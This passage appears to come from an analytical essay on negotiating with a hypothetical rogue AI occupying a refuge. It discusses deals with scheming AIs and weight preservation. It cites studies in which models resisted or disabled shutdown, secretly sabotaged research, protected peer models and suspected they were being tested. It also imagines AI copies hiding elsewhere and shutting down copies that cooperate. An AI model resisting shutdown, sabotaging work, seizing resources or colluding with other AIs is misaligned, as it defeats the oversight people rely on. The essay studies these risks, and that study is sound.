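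Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports on the first model to go through the company's whole deprecation process. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also asked the model what it would like, and then gave it a place to publish essays. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

It is unclear whether a promise to keep the weights would change an AI's behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again, which suggests that storage alone may not be enough. A reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* proposed restarting old models from time to time. But Thorstad reports that the three models DeepMind tested stopped resisting when they learned that a more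 capable system would replace them, even though they would be wiped.

Keeping the weights would also conflict with the besieger's aim of neutralizing the AI, and somebody would have to guard the file for as long as the promise lasted. The developer would usually have the same weights already, in which case the promise would add little danger but would also be worth less to the AI, particularly if the developer had already promised to keep them.

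### Paying an AI to cooperate

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AIs that secretly work against their developers. In return, such an AI would reveal its real aims, stop sabotaging safety research and report security weaknesses. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, and the AI could spend it on anything harmless. The offer is meant for AIs with at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, which might prefer a modest, fairly certain reward. Redwood Research expects many powerful AIs to ignore such offers and try to take over.

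An occupant cut off from every network might be weak enough to find this kind of offer attractive. The most valuable thing it could sell would probably be a list of its copies elsewhere. The besieger could check that each listed copy existed, but not that the list was complete. Redwood Research suggests holding back most of the payment until people can judge whether the AI kept the deal. The foundation could, for instance, pay only if no unlisted copy appeared for ten years. An occupant that did not age might mind the delay less than a human prisoner would.

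Paying the occupant might encourage other AIs to seize sites, much as ransoms encourage kidnappers. The occupant might also invent dangers to raise its price. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal objected that an AI could overstate the threat from its successor in this way, and an occupant could likewise overstate the threat from its copies.

Politics could also be an obstacle. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the idea as far outside mainstream opinion. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* covers only agreements that a small group of developers, researchers or funders could make on their own, but a commander outside a refuge would probably need a government's approval. Netanyahu had political trouble at home over letting even 200 men leave Rafah.

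### Why the occupant might not believe an offer

An AI can't go to court if people break a promise to it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that an AI that stands to gain from continued trade would have less reason to attack people. These legal rights could not be arranged during a siege, and they would not protect the AI if the government itself broke the deal. Redwood Research's foundation would need less legal change, since its human trustees could sign contracts on the AI's behalf, but the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the besieger.

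AIs also have reasons to distrust people, because researchers invent managers, emails and shutdowns to see how models react, and developers sometimes train models on made-up facts. An occupant might think the besieger's offer, or the whole siege, was another test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put models in a scenario where they could sabotage research they objected to. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. An occupant that suspected a test might agree to terms because it thought that was the right answer, and then break them.

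Small promises that people have already kept might help persuade an AI to negotiate or give up. Redwood Research recommends making deals with immediate payment when an AI can immediately show better behaviour, to build a record of kept promises. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 3 could become part of such a record. The besieger could do little to build this record after the siege had begun, and a single well-known betrayal of another AI could ruin it.

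The besieger would have just as much reason to doubt the occupant. A model does not automatically carry memories from one session to the next, so an AI might agree to terms and later have no memory of them. Redwood Research suggests putting a written summary of the deal at the start of later sessions or training the model on documents about it. In a refuge, the besieger would have to rely on the occupant to pass the summary to every server.

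### A garrison of copies

Fighters in a human garrison usually lose the will to fight at different times, because hunger and lack of sleep affect some sooner than others. Broadcasts offer those who are wavering a way out. If a broadcast gave each of 100 fighters an independent 10% chance of walking out, about ten would leave, and the chance that nobody left would be only about one in 38,000. The besieger could repeat the broadcast to wear the garrison down.

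If the refuge ran 100 copies of the same model and they all always reacted alike, the same broadcast would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of ending the defence at once. The besieger would see no gradual desertions to show that the pressure was working. Repeating the message might not help either, if the copies' reason for refusing had not changed.

Copies of a real model do not always react alike. A model's output is usually partly random, and copies working on different jobs have different information. In Palisade's first trials, o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the research in 11 of 20 runs, intervened openly in eight, and did not intervene in one.

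Some copies in a refuge might therefore accept terms while others refused. This would matter less than a split in a human garrison, because the copies that refused could shut down those that had agreed and start new ones with no memory of the offer. A copy that controlled the doors or the generators could help the besieger more, but only if it acted before the others stopped it.

Some evidence suggests AIs might protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said the prompts never mentioned protecting other models, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

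A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, also found this behaviour, but models were about as likely to protect a human employee facing dismissal as an AI facing shutdown. They may have been protecting any colleague, human or AI. If so, the copies in a refuge might also try to protect their human keepers, and a besieger might persuade them to let the keepers leave.

Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop at different points in a task, and nothing in the results resembles exhaustion. On one set of programming tasks, failures to stop rose from 0.3% to 1.2% as the work went on. On the other set, they peaked at 4.5% near the middle and then fell to 1.9%. These changes probably reflect the state of the work, since some models refused because they had nearly finished. A besieger has no reason to expect an AI occupant to be more willing to give up in the tenth week than in the first.

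Experiments on single models or small groups can't show what a hundred copies would do under weeks of pressure, so there is very little evidence that they would all hold out or all yield. Broadcasts would have a more predictable effect on any human keepers, who need sleep and may have families outside.
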